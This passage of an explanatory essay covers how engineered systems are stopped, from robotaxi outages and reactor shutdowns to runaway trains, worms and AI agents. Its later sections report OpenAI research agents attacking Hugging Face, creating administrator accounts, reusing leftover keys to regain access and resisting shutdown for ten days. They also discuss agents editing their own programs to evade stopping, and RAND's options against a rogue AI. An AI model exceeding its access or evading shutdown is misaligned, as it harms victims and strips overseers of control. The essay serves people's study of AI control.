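The requests also continue, because a car that gets past one dark traffic light soon reaches another. Suppose each car can drive for five minutes before it needs another answer. At 20 answers a minute for 600 cars, each car gets one every 30 minutes, so it drives for five minutes and then stands still for 25. At any moment, about 500 of the cars are standing in the road. The company would need about 100 people to keep up with the requests.

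Growth can make this worse. Random variation in the number of requests grows only with the square root of the average, so a bigger fleet needs proportionally fewer spare staff. If ten people are busy on average, the number typically varies by about three either way. If 1,000 are busy, it varies by about 32. A fleet of 60,000 cars could therefore manage on a normal day with about 1,100 people, instead of the 2,000 needed to match the smaller fleet's ratio. But if all 60,000 cars sent a request at once, the last would wait 55 minutes. A company that operates in many cities has some protection, since during a power cut in one city, staff who serve the others can help.

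The order of the answers matters too. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some of the stopped cars were blocking others. If five cars are in a row, answering the four at the back first frees none of them. Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suspects that companies are poor at sorting requests when there are too many, and that this could cause even longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. (Stopped cars also slow the traffic that retrieval crews have to drive through, so the jam can become another self-sustaining overload.)

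Smith wrote before Waymo had explained what happened, and he also considered that the power cut might have taken down the wireless networks, or that the cars might have rejected all the advice they received. Waymo's explanation suggests that the queue was the cause. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

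Waymo did have a command that could reach the whole fleet. Such a command doesn't need a separate decision for each car, so twenty people can send it as easily as a hundred. Waymo suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that Mayor Lurie said he had called Waymo's co-chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the road immediately. An earlier order would presumably have spared the city much of the trouble.

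Afterwards, Waymo began giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they hesitate less at dark junctions. In the example, if cars could handle nine out of ten of these junctions without help, they would send about 12 requests a minute, which 20 people could answer. But the software would then have to be right more often without anyone checking it, and this fix applies only to power cuts. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026. In November, the company again suspended service there because cars were getting stuck on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

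### Wuhan, March 2026

The Chinese company Baidu had a more sudden failure in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that its Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). More than 100 cars had stopped, some of them in fast-moving traffic. AP reported that one passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that help was on its way, and eventually got out alone.

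The police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. In July, the Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) noted that neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, claims that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping where they were. It gives no source for this, although EVMagz reports that Baidu's customer service had also mentioned network problems.

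If that explanation is right, the cars followed their lost-link plan correctly. Stopping on the spot may be acceptable for one car in a quiet street, but these cars were on ring roads and elevated highways. 凤凰网科技 reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger who waited almost two hours on an elevated road for traffic police to rescue them. The plan also left passengers dependent on remote help when a hundred cars needed it at the same time. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

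Baidu suspended the service across the city the next day, and regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi licences for about three months. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require driverless cars to use their onboard systems to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote assistance. Baidu's cars were reportedly taking passengers again in three districts of Wuhan by 3 August.

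## How off-switches work, and systems that cannot safely be stopped at once

As with a lost-link plan, designers decide in advance what an off-switch turns off, what keeps running and where the machine ends up, usually without knowing the circumstances in which people will use the switch.

### The emergency stop

The emergency stop on a factory machine is usually a red button on a yellow background. The international standard ISO 13850 sets out how it must work. According to Perez, two of its central requirements are that a single human action triggers the stop and that the stop overrides all other functions. The button stays down once pressed, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Otherwise a worker who had just freed a colleague's sleeve from the rollers could start them again by resetting the button.

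Pressing the button does not always cut the power immediately. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The power goes off at once, and the moving parts coast or brake mechanically to rest | A small drill |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine under power, and then the power goes off | A heavy roller |
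| 2 | The motors brake the machine, and the power stays on | A robot arm holding its position between tasks |

An emergency stop has to be category 0, which cuts the power at once, or category 1, which brakes the machine and then cuts the power, because a machine that still has power might move again. A category 0 stop can be slower. If a heavy roller takes 40 seconds to coast to rest and its motor can brake it in two, cutting the power at once keeps the roller moving against a trapped hand for 38 seconds longer. But a category 1 stop relies on the motor and its electronics, which may be what has gone wrong, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a few seconds even if the machine is still moving.

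### Stops that need no command

A stop button works only if someone presses it, so engineers also build machines that stop unless something keeps them going. A dead-man's control, for example, applies a train's brakes unless the driver holds down a pedal or handle. This failed near Waterfall, south of Sydney, in January 2003, when a driver had a heart attack. An official inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal in place. The train derailed on a curve, killing him and six passengers. Many trains now also have a vigilance device, which applies the brakes if the driver does nothing for a set time.

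A watchdog timer does the same job for software. It counts down from, say, 200 milliseconds, and the program restarts the count each time it completes a cycle. If the program freezes, the count reaches zero and the timer stops the machine. But a faulty program that doesn't freeze can keep restarting the count. A simple watchdog would not have stopped Knight Capital's software, which ran for 45 minutes without freezing while it lost the firm's money.

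Both devices are examples of fail-safe design, in which losing power or a signal moves a system to its safe state. In a lift, an electromagnet holds the brake open against a spring, so if the power fails, the spring closes the brake and the lift stops. Valves in chemical plants often work the same way. A fail-safe shutdown can also expose an attack. According to Perez, investigators discovered the Triton malware only because it accidentally put the safety controllers into their fail-safe state, which shut the plant down.

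### Layers of protection

A refinery or chemical plant usually has several layers of protection. If the pressure in a tank gets too high, an alarm alerts the operators. If they don't correct it, an automatic shutdown system with its own sensors and logic closes valves. If that fails too, a relief valve lets the pressure out, and walls contain any spill.

Each layer can catch failures that the others miss, but a layer that depends on people can fail even when its equipment works. In 2014, the control room at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, received several high-pressure alarms. Perez recounts that the operators attributed them to a familiar problem with condensed water in the pipes. The real cause was a toxic chemical, which escaped and killed four workers.

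IEC 61511, the standard for automatic shutdown systems in such plants, groups them by how likely they are to fail when needed. Each level allows a tenth as many failures as the level below it. A level 1 system may fail up to one time in ten, and a level 3 system up to one time in a thousand.

### How to calculate the chance of failure

A stop device does nothing most of the time, so it can break without anyone noticing until the next test or emergency. Suppose a switch develops such a hidden fault at a rate *λ* of 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years on average. Engineers test it every year (*T* = 1) and repair any fault they find. At a time *t* after the test, the chance that it has broken is about *λt*, which rises from zero to 0.02 by the next test. The average is

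*λT*/2 = 0.01

This average is the switch's probability of failure on demand. A second switch of the same kind, able to stop the machine alone, would reduce it to

(*λT*)²/3 ≈ 0.00013

This is slightly higher than 0.01 × 0.01 because each switch is most likely to be broken just before its annual test, and both are tested at the same time. Testing them six months apart would lower the figure to about 0.00008.

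These calculations assume that the switches fail independently. But the same flood, bad batch of parts or careless technician can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If a share *β* of the faults affects both switches, the chance becomes roughly

*βλT*/2 + ((1 − *β*)*λT*)²/3

With *β* = 0.1, this is about 0.0011, and shared causes account for about nine-tenths of it. The last column of this table shows what the figures mean for a machine that needs an emergency stop once in ten years:

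| Arrangement | Chance of failure when needed | Average time between failed stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One switch | 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| Two independent switches | 0.00013 | 75,000 years |
| Two switches, a tenth of faults shared | 0.0011 | 9,000 years |
| Three switches, a tenth of faults shared | 0.0010 | 10,000 years |
| Two switches, a tenth of faults shared, tested every three months | 0.00026 | 39,000 years |

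Adding the third switch barely reduces the risk, while testing more often cuts it by about three-quarters. Using two different kinds of switch may also help, because they share fewer weaknesses. *β* is usually the number engineers know least about, because shared failures are rare and every plant is different.

Extra switches also cause more false trips. Many plants therefore use three sensors and shut down only when at least two detect a problem, so a single faulty sensor cannot shut down the plant. With the same rate of independent faults, this arrangement would fail to shut down the plant about once in every 2,500 times it needed to.

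### Salem, February 1983

The Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey had two circuit breakers that supplied power to the mechanisms holding up a reactor's control rods. If either breaker opened, the rods would drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. The breakers were fail-safe too. In each one, a coil held back a spring while it received voltage, so the automatic protection system only had to cut the voltage for the spring to open the breaker.

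On 25 February 1983, the water level in a steam generator fell too low while the reactor was starting up. The protection system removed the voltage, but neither breaker opened because their fail-safe spring mechanisms had stuck. Investigators blamed wear and poor maintenance. About 30 seconds later, an operator shut down the reactor with the manual switch, which also sent power to another coil in each breaker and forced it open. Unlike the spring mechanisms, these coils needed electricity to open the breakers.

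The investigators discovered that the automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier. On that occasion an operator had shut down the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so nobody noticed that the signal had failed to open both breakers, and the station restarted the reactor without repairing them. Neither failure caused any damage, and the reactor was at low power in both cases. American regulators later required similar reactors to use the second coil for automatic shutdowns as well.

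### Systems with no immediate safe state

Dropping the control rods only begins a reactor shutdown, whereas an escalator, Perez's example of a simple stop, can generally be stopped safely at once. A sudden stop can still make riders fall, so for ordinary halts Washington's escalators slowed gently over up to 60 inches. The city's transit authority long avoided drawing attention to the emergency buttons because it feared pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

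Some systems need a sequenced stop, in which operators shut the system down in a set order, because an abrupt halt can itself cause a disaster. An aircraft in flight, for example, can only stop safely by landing. When American regulators grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, their order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

Chemical reactions can also continue after workers go home. On the morning of Saturday 10 July 1976, workers at a plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, stopped a batch partway through for the weekend and turned off the heating and the stirrer. The hot steel wall above the liquid kept warming its top layer, and without stirring the heat stayed there. The heat started a slow reaction, which sped up as it produced more heat. Some hours later the pressure burst a safety disc and released a cloud containing dioxin. Keeping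 the stirrer on and cooling the batch before leaving would have been safer.

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat too, because the fragments of split atoms go on decaying after the chain reaction stops. A common approximation for this decay heat, as a share of the reactor's earlier power, is

*P*(*t*)/*P*₀ ≈ 0.062 × [*t*⁻⁰·² − (*t* + *T*)⁻⁰·²]

where *t* is the number of seconds since the shutdown and *T* is how long the reactor had been running. After a year of operation, this gives about 6% one second after the shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.4% after a day. A reactor that normally makes 2,400 megawatts of heat would still be making about 10 megawatts the next day, enough to boil away four litres of cold water every second.

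At Fukushima, in Japan, the three reactors running on 11 March 2011 shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment, a common-cause failure. Without enough cooling, the fuel in all three reactors melted over the next few days.

One of these reactors had a condenser that could have cooled it for some hours without electric pumps. Its fail-safe valves were designed to close if they lost their control signal, because a lost signal might mean a broken pipe, and closing the valves would then stop radioactive steam from leaking out. Japanese government investigators concluded that the valves had probably closed when the flood cut off the control power, which stopped cooling that the reactor badly needed, and that the operators did not realise for hours that the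 valves had closed.

### Chernobyl's shutdown button

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, seconds after its operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. Soviet officials at first blamed the operators almost entirely. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, put more of the blame on the reactor's design, including its control rods.

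In this type of reactor, graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split atoms, while the cooling water absorbs some of them. Each control rod contained a much stronger absorber than water. Water filling the space left by a raised rod would have kept absorbing neutrons, so the designers attached a length of graphite below the absorber to keep the water out. This gave each rod a bigger effect when it moved.

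But the core was seven metres high and the graphite only four and a half. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and below it. Pressing the button then had these effects:

1. The raised rods began to move down together, at about 0.4 metres a second.
2. At the bottom of the core, the graphite pushed out the water over about three seconds. This removed an absorber, so the chain reaction there sped up.
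3. At the top, the absorbing parts of the rods entered and slowed the reaction. This did little for the bottom, because the two halves of the huge core were behaving almost like separate reactors that night.
4. The extra heat at the bottom turned more water into steam, which absorbs far fewer neutrons, so the power rose further.

The rods needed 18 seconds to reach the bottom, where they would eventually have stopped the reaction.

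This was dangerous only if too many rods were fully raised. The operators were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. While they prepared, the reactor's power fell almost to zero and xenon, a waste product that absorbs neutrons, built up. They raised nearly all the rods to get the power back up. Later calculations showed that the rods still in the core had the effect of only eight fully inserted rods, when the minimum was 15.

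According to a Soviet commission's report, reprinted by the IAEA, the button strongly reduced the reaction when the core held the equivalent of 30 rods. With 15, it had only a weak effect in the first six seconds, and with seven, it sped up the reaction for the first eight. The operators knew of the minimum number of rods but thought it was meant to help them spread the power evenly. They also could not easily check the current number, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from their controls and took 10 to 15 minutes.

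They pressed the button at 1:23:40 a.m. Three seconds later, alarms showed that the power was too high and rising too fast. Six seconds after that, another signal indicated that a fuel channel had burst. The rods jammed before they reached the bottom.

The IAEA considers the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" but warns that the exact cause may never be certain. The pumps were already slowing down, so more steam was forming, which could have started the surge without the rods. The operators had also switched off a safeguard that would have shut down the reactor automatically 36 seconds earlier, when the test began. In its first report, in 1986, the IAEA said this safeguard would have saved the reactor. It rejected that conclusion in its 1992 report, because an automatic shutdown would have used the same rods and might only have destroyed the reactor sooner.

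Engineers had discovered the problem in 1983, during tests of a new reactor in Lithuania and of the Chernobyl reactor itself. The chief designer told other power stations and promised changes, but did not make them. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. But an emergency button has to work in abnormal conditions, because that is when operators are most likely to need it. After the accident, Soviet engineers fitted new rods without the lower column of water and cut the insertion time to 12 seconds. They also added separate fast rods that take effect in less than 2.5 seconds.

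### The parked train at Lac-Mégantic

A stopped machine may also start again. On the night of 5 July 2013, a driver parked a freight train carrying crude oil on a slope in Quebec, seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. He left one engine running to supply air to the locomotives' brakes. After he had gone, the engine caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions required, and the fire went out. The shutdown also cut off the air supply to the brakes, and an hour later the train rolled away. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed in the town centre, where the burning oil killed 47 people.

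The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* gives the forces involved:

| | Braking force in pounds |
| --- | --- |
| Needed to hold the train | 146,700 |
| From the seven hand brakes the driver had set | 48,600 |
| From the locomotives' air brakes at first | 215,500 |
| From the locomotives' air brakes when the train began to move | 97,400 |

With the engine running, the train had far more braking force than it needed. Once the engine was off, the air leaked away at about one pound per square inch a minute, until the total braking force fell just below 146,700 pounds.

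Hand brakes don't need air, and the rules required them to hold the train by themselves. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* explains that the driver left the locomotives' air brakes on when he tested the hand brakes, which gave the false impression that the hand brakes were enough. The forces the board measured suggest that about a dozen more hand brakes on the tank cars would have held the train. In a trial with a similar train, setting 11 more took only eight extra minutes.

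Trains also have a fail-safe brake. A pipe full of compressed air runs along the whole train, and if the pressure drops quickly, for instance because the train breaks in two, each car applies its brakes using air from its own tank. But a slow leak doesn't trigger the brakes. In one test, investigators let out almost all the air over 75 minutes, and the car's brakes never came on.

The vigilance device could have been another safeguard, because on most locomotives it applies the brakes if someone switches off the electricity, as the firefighters did. But a previous owner had connected this locomotive's device directly to the battery, so it still had power and did not apply the brakes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada tested eight of the railway's locomotives and found that five did not brake when the electricity was switched off.

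Part of the train ran away a second time. The front locomotives had rolled through the town and stopped on an uphill slope. About an hour and a half later, with their air brakes empty, they rolled back towards the town and hit the locomotives behind them. Railway officials then tightened the hand brakes.

### Stopping one train among many

Stopping a moving train can also put it in the path of the next one. Perez uses the railway as the example of a networked stop, which people have to coordinate with the rest of the system.

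In 1898 London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, about a quarter of an hour's walk, unless he reached a signal box sooner. On the way he placed small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no other signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal. This is fail-safe design applied to messages, since a lost message leads to a stop.

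The method became impractical as trains got faster. Doubling a train's speed roughly quadruples its braking distance, so the guard would have had to walk much further. Railways now use radios, telephones and a clip that connects the two rails. The signalling system detects trains when their wheels connect the rails electrically, so the clip makes the track appear occupied and the signals behind turn to danger automatically.

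Passenger alarms have changed as well. On current trains, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely and staff can help them. This is usually better than stopping in a tunnel, but passengers may think the alarm has failed. When a carriage filled with smoke at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response. About 13 people, some of them children, climbed out onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 passengers left a train in similar circumstances. The alarm had worked in both cases, but nobody had told the passengers.

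### What a stop has to specify

The designer of a stop has to specify what halts, in what order, and what state the system should end up in. The order matters because some parts have to keep working while others shut down:

| System | What halts first | What has to keep working | Final state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalator | The motor | The brake | Steps at rest |
| Chemical reactor | Heating and the supply of ingredients | Stirring and cooling | Too cool to react |
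| Nuclear reactor | The chain reaction | Cooling | Cold, with cooling for as long as the fuel needs it |
| Train parked on a slope | The wheels | Air brakes, until the hand brakes are on | Hand brakes alone hold it |
| Aircraft | The journey, by diverting to an airport | Engines and steering | On the ground |

The specification also has to state which conditions the system can be stopped from, and how long the final state lasts unattended. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button, or something similar, that halts them in a "safe state". Perez points out that the Act doesn't define "safe state".

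Stopping an AI agent safely may be hard. A halted agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to deal with each of them. For example, if a company asks an agent to change its insurer and someone stops the agent after it has cancelled the old policy but before it has bought the new one, the company is left uninsured.

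## Stopping a system that runs in many places

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI agent to clear some old stock. The agent starts a helper program for each of three online marketplaces, schedules price cuts for midnight and e-mails a courier. That evening he changes his mind and closes the agent's window, but this may stop very little. On many computers, a helper program can keep running after the program that started it has ended. The price cuts are already in the marketplaces' own schedules, and the courier already has the e-mail. The helpers also hold digital keys to the shop's accounts, which often work until they expire, even if someone changes the password.

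The shopkeeper can deal with each of these separately if he knows about them all, but the marketplaces and the courier control some of the switches. A helper he stopped may also start running again, because engineers often set programs to restart each other after a crash. They spread a system over many machines so that it will survive the loss of a few, which means it will also keep running when someone switches one off.

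### Agreeing to stop over a bad connection

Even if a command can reach every part, the parts may not be able to agree to stop together. Suppose two cranes are lifting one long beam. If one stops and the other doesn't, the beam tips, so neither driver will stop without being sure the other will too. They can't see each other, and their radio sometimes loses messages.

The first driver radios "stop at noon", but she can't tell whether the message arrived, so she waits for a reply. The second driver replies, but he can't tell whether she heard him, and if she didn't, she will go on lifting. So he needs her to confirm that she got his reply, and she then needs him to confirm that he got her confirmation.

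No finite number of messages solves this. Suppose some exchanges would make both drivers stop together no matter which messages the radio lost, and consider the shortest. The driver who sends its last message can't know whether it arrived, so she has to stop either way. The other driver then has to stop even if he never receives it, or the beam would tip. The exchange therefore works without its last message, so it wasn't the shortest. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after a version in which two armies have to attack together and the enemy may capture their messengers.

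The proof rules out certainty, but the drivers can still get close to it. If the radio loses one message in ten at random, sending the order six times leaves a one-in-a-million chance that none arrives, though if the radio is broken, all six will fail. The drivers could also agree on a stopping time before they start. Permissions that expire unless someone renews them use the same idea.

Most systems don't need all their parts to stop at the same moment. A company that switches off 1,000 copies of a program usually won't mind if some stop a minute early, but it will have difficulty knowing when every copy has stopped. If 990 copies confirm the order, the other ten may still be running, or they may have stopped but their replies were lost. The company can safely repeat the order, but it has to check the machines themselves to be sure those ten have stopped.

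### The race between spread and removal

A program that copies itself also puts the people removing it in a race. Suppose the number of copies doubles every hour if nobody interferes. This is a growth rate *b* of ln 2, or about 0.69 an hour. Defenders find and stop each copy after two hours on average, so they remove copies at a rate *r* of 0.5 an hour. The number of copies *N* then follows

*N*′ = (*b* − *r*) *N* = 0.19 *N*

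The total still doubles every 3.6 hours, even though the defenders eventually stop every copy they face. One copy becomes about 100 in a day, compared with 17 million without any defence. To keep the total from growing, the defenders have to cut the average time they take to stop a copy from two hours to 87 minutes. If they cut it to one hour, 1,000 copies will fall to about one within a day.

A single big clean-up helps only briefly. If the defenders delete 99% of the copies at once and then go back to their usual rate of deletion, the total returns to its previous level after a day.

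Acting early helps much more, partly because of luck. If copying and removal happen at random moments, the next thing to happen to a copy is removal with probability *r*/(*b* + *r*), and otherwise it makes a second copy. Let *q* be the chance that a copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. Then

*q* = *r*/(*b* + *r*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *r*)

and the relevant solution is *q* = *r*/*b*, or about 0.72. A single copy will therefore probably die out, even though the average number is growing. With ten copies, all ten lines have to die out, and the chance falls to about 4%.

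Defenders can also slow the spread by repairing the weakness that lets the program in. If copies try machines at random and a share *p* of them is immune, the growth rate falls to *b*(1 − *p*), which drops below 0.5 once about 28% of the machines are immune. If defenders delete a copy without repairing the machine, the program can infect it again.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It destroyed no files, and he seems to have wanted it to spread quietly. Each copy checked whether another was already running on the same machine. But an administrator could have kept the program out by running a fake copy, so Morris made it ignore the check one time in seven.

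This was far too often, and copies piled up on the same machines until those machines could do little but run them. Restarting a computer cleared the copies, but new ones soon arrived from connected computers. The worm is usually estimated to have reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, though this figure was little more than a guess.

Morris had given the program no way to receive commands, so he couldn't call it off. Within hours he contacted a friend at Harvard, who sent out an anonymous message in the middle of the night with an apology and three steps for keeping the worm out. The message had to cross the network that the worm was clogging, and some administrators had disconnected their mail computers to protect them. It got through too late to help. By then, programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere had taken the worm apart and were circulating their own repairs.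 (Disconnecting protected some sites from the worm but also cut them off from these repairs.)

Even a prompt message wouldn't have stopped the worm directly, because each administrator would still have had to read it, believe an anonymous stranger and repair the machines. But it might have helped administrators make many computers immune some hours sooner, which matters a great deal when a program is spreading exponentially.

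### A contract that nobody could pause

Morris left out an off-switch, but some designers include one and deliberately let it expire, as happened with Balancer, a service for trading digital currencies that runs on blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and update by the same rules. It can store programs, called smart contracts, that hold money and pay it out automatically. Since every computer runs the same contract, switching off one machine doesn't stop it. The contract can be paused only if it contains a pause command and somebody has the right to use it.

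Balancer's contracts included a pause command. In its older pools of money, the command stopped working a set time after launch, so that customers wouldn't have to trust anyone with a permanent power to freeze their funds. On 3 November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error in one type of pool to take more than $100 million. An automatic safeguard paused the newer pools of that type, but many of the older ones had passed their time limit, and Balancer's team could no longer pause them.

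Others intervened in the parts of the system they controlled. StakeWise, which had issued one of the stolen currencies, used powers in its contract to take back about $20 million. The operators of Berachain, a smaller blockchain that ran a version of Balancer's code, halted the entire chain. This kept the stolen money there from leaving but also stopped everyone else's transactions.

Balancer's designers feared that whoever held a permanent pause command could abuse it or lose it to a thief, so letting the command expire was a reasonable choice. It was also an unlucky one, because the rounding error was still there after the time limit and the system still needed a pause.

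### Where to stop an AI agent

AI agents also have several stopping points, often in different hands. Perez separates the model from the program that runs it. A model asked to send an e-mail only produces a request, and the e-mail goes out because the program holds the account and carries out the request. The passwords and digital keys that open such accounts are the agent's credentials. Together with the computers, this makes four places to intervene:

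| What someone halts | What stops | What may carry on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | New decisions | Commands already given, scheduled tasks, and the program itself if it can switch to another model |
| The program | New actions by that copy | Helper programs, other copies, and work already handed to other services |
| The credentials | Actions in the accounts they open | Everything the agent does elsewhere |
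| The computers | Every program running on them | Copies on other computers, and work already handed to other services |

The credentials are probably the best place for the shopkeeper to start. Revoking the keys to his marketplace accounts shuts out all the helpers, including any he doesn't know about. It doesn't cancel the midnight price cuts, so he needs a new key to remove them himself.

Perez argues that stopping a model's program or revoking its credentials works whatever the model produces, because the program is ordinary software. A model may write that it refuses to stop, but it can't act on that refusal if its program no longer has access to anything. The argument depends on the agent being unable to change the program or its permissions. That is harder to ensure when the agent's job is to write and run code, since it may be able to modify its own program or find other credentials.

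The developer usually controls the model, the customer who deploys the agent controls the program, and a cloud company controls the computers. Perez points out that each can stop only part of the system. A bank or e-mail service may control the credentials, but it may see only a customer with a valid password.

### Stopping the agents that attacked Hugging Face

Fortune (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 9 to 13 July 2026, and that most of their 17,600 actions failed.

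Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a swarm of short-lived computing environments that received commands through public services and kept moving between them. There was no single machine to switch off, so Hugging Face secured its own systems by closing the way in, rebuilding the affected computers and replacing the credentials the agents had taken. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

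This shut the agents out of Hugging Face but did not switch them off. OpenAI could have done that, but neither company yet knew the agents were OpenAI's. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The following day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

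Attribution therefore took 11 days from the start of the attack and a week from its end. OpenAI then had to stop the agents in stages:

| Date in July | What OpenAI halted or removed |
| --- | --- |
| 19–20 | The tests, six computing environments and 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and 311 storage areas they had used for messages |
| By 23 | All reported work involving that family of research models |
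| 25 | All training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it |
| 29 | Another version from the same family, which investigators had only just identified |

OpenAI owned the models, the programs and most of the computers, yet it took ten days from the first alarm to find and stop the last version. The earlier searches missed that version, probably because it was little used.

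Key material and files also remained after a test run ended. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents using a different model found the key material in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. The agents had also kept files in an account with an outside company, and OpenAI had to arrange the removal of those files separately.

OpenAI could not easily check that it had stopped every agent, because people did not know how many had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had put the number at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). An outside review by METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, put it at roughly 700. METR's review and OpenAI's own report came out on the same day, six weeks after the attack.

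Attribution would matter even more in an attack on several countries. In *Infinite Potential*, the American research organisation RAND describes an exercise it ran in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. If a company or a foreign government owns the agents, it may be able to switch them off much faster than the victims can, but somebody has to know to ask the owner.

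### Hosted models and downloadable weights

When a company hosts a model, it runs the model on computers it controls and customers send in requests, so it can withdraw the model from everyone at once. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The stop worked quickly, but it also cut off many users the order did not cover. Perez recounts that the company cut off everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality, and that it restored full access in stages by 1 July.

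Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help, and deleting the original file doesn't remove the copies. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on a public file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating. Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model can also run it without its developer.

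Publishing weights removes one of the four stopping points, the developer's control over the model. The other three remain, because a downloaded model still needs a program, credentials and a computer. A large model's size also limits where it can spread. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of fast memory, or at least six specialised chips with 192 gigabytes each. Such a model can't run unnoticed on ordinary laptops, though much smaller models can.

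Defenders sometimes benefit from a model that nobody else can switch off. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it. Attackers can download the same model, and its developer can't stop either group from using it.

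### Stopping a rogue AI everywhere

The most extreme case is a dangerous AI system with copies around the world that nobody can command. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three responses that the United States might attempt quickly and alone. It assumes that the AI threatens human welfare on a vast scale and can keep running without human maintenance.

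One response is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which sends out a pulse of energy that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The computers might still survive, because a windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of the pulse to a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection.

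The power grid would probably suffer more, and so would everyone who depends on it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. If the AI survived on protected machines, people would have destroyed many of their own means of fighting it.

A second response is to shut down the internet so that copies can't spread or coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this:

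- Network companies could stop announcing the routes that traffic should take. This would need nearly all the largest companies to act together, and many of them are outside the United States.
- The organisations that run the top level of the internet's address book could switch it off. There are only 12, nine of them American, but other computers keep copies of the entries, so most look-ups would go on working for about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses and do without the address book.
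- People could physically disconnect the cables and the buildings where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest buildings and some key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 such buildings and 600 existing or planned cables, plus private links and satellites.

Hospitals, banks, factories and emergency services also depend on the internet, so shutting it down would do enormous harm. At best, the shutdown would contain the AI, and people would then have to find and delete every copy without using the internet to organise the search.

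The third response is to release other software against the AI. One type would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up their computing power, leaving less for the AI. Another would find and delete copies of the AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are more promising than the other two responses, partly because governments could give the second type whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But nobody has built either type. The second type might also fail if it were tightly restricted, and if it had enough freedom to succeed, it might escape control itself.

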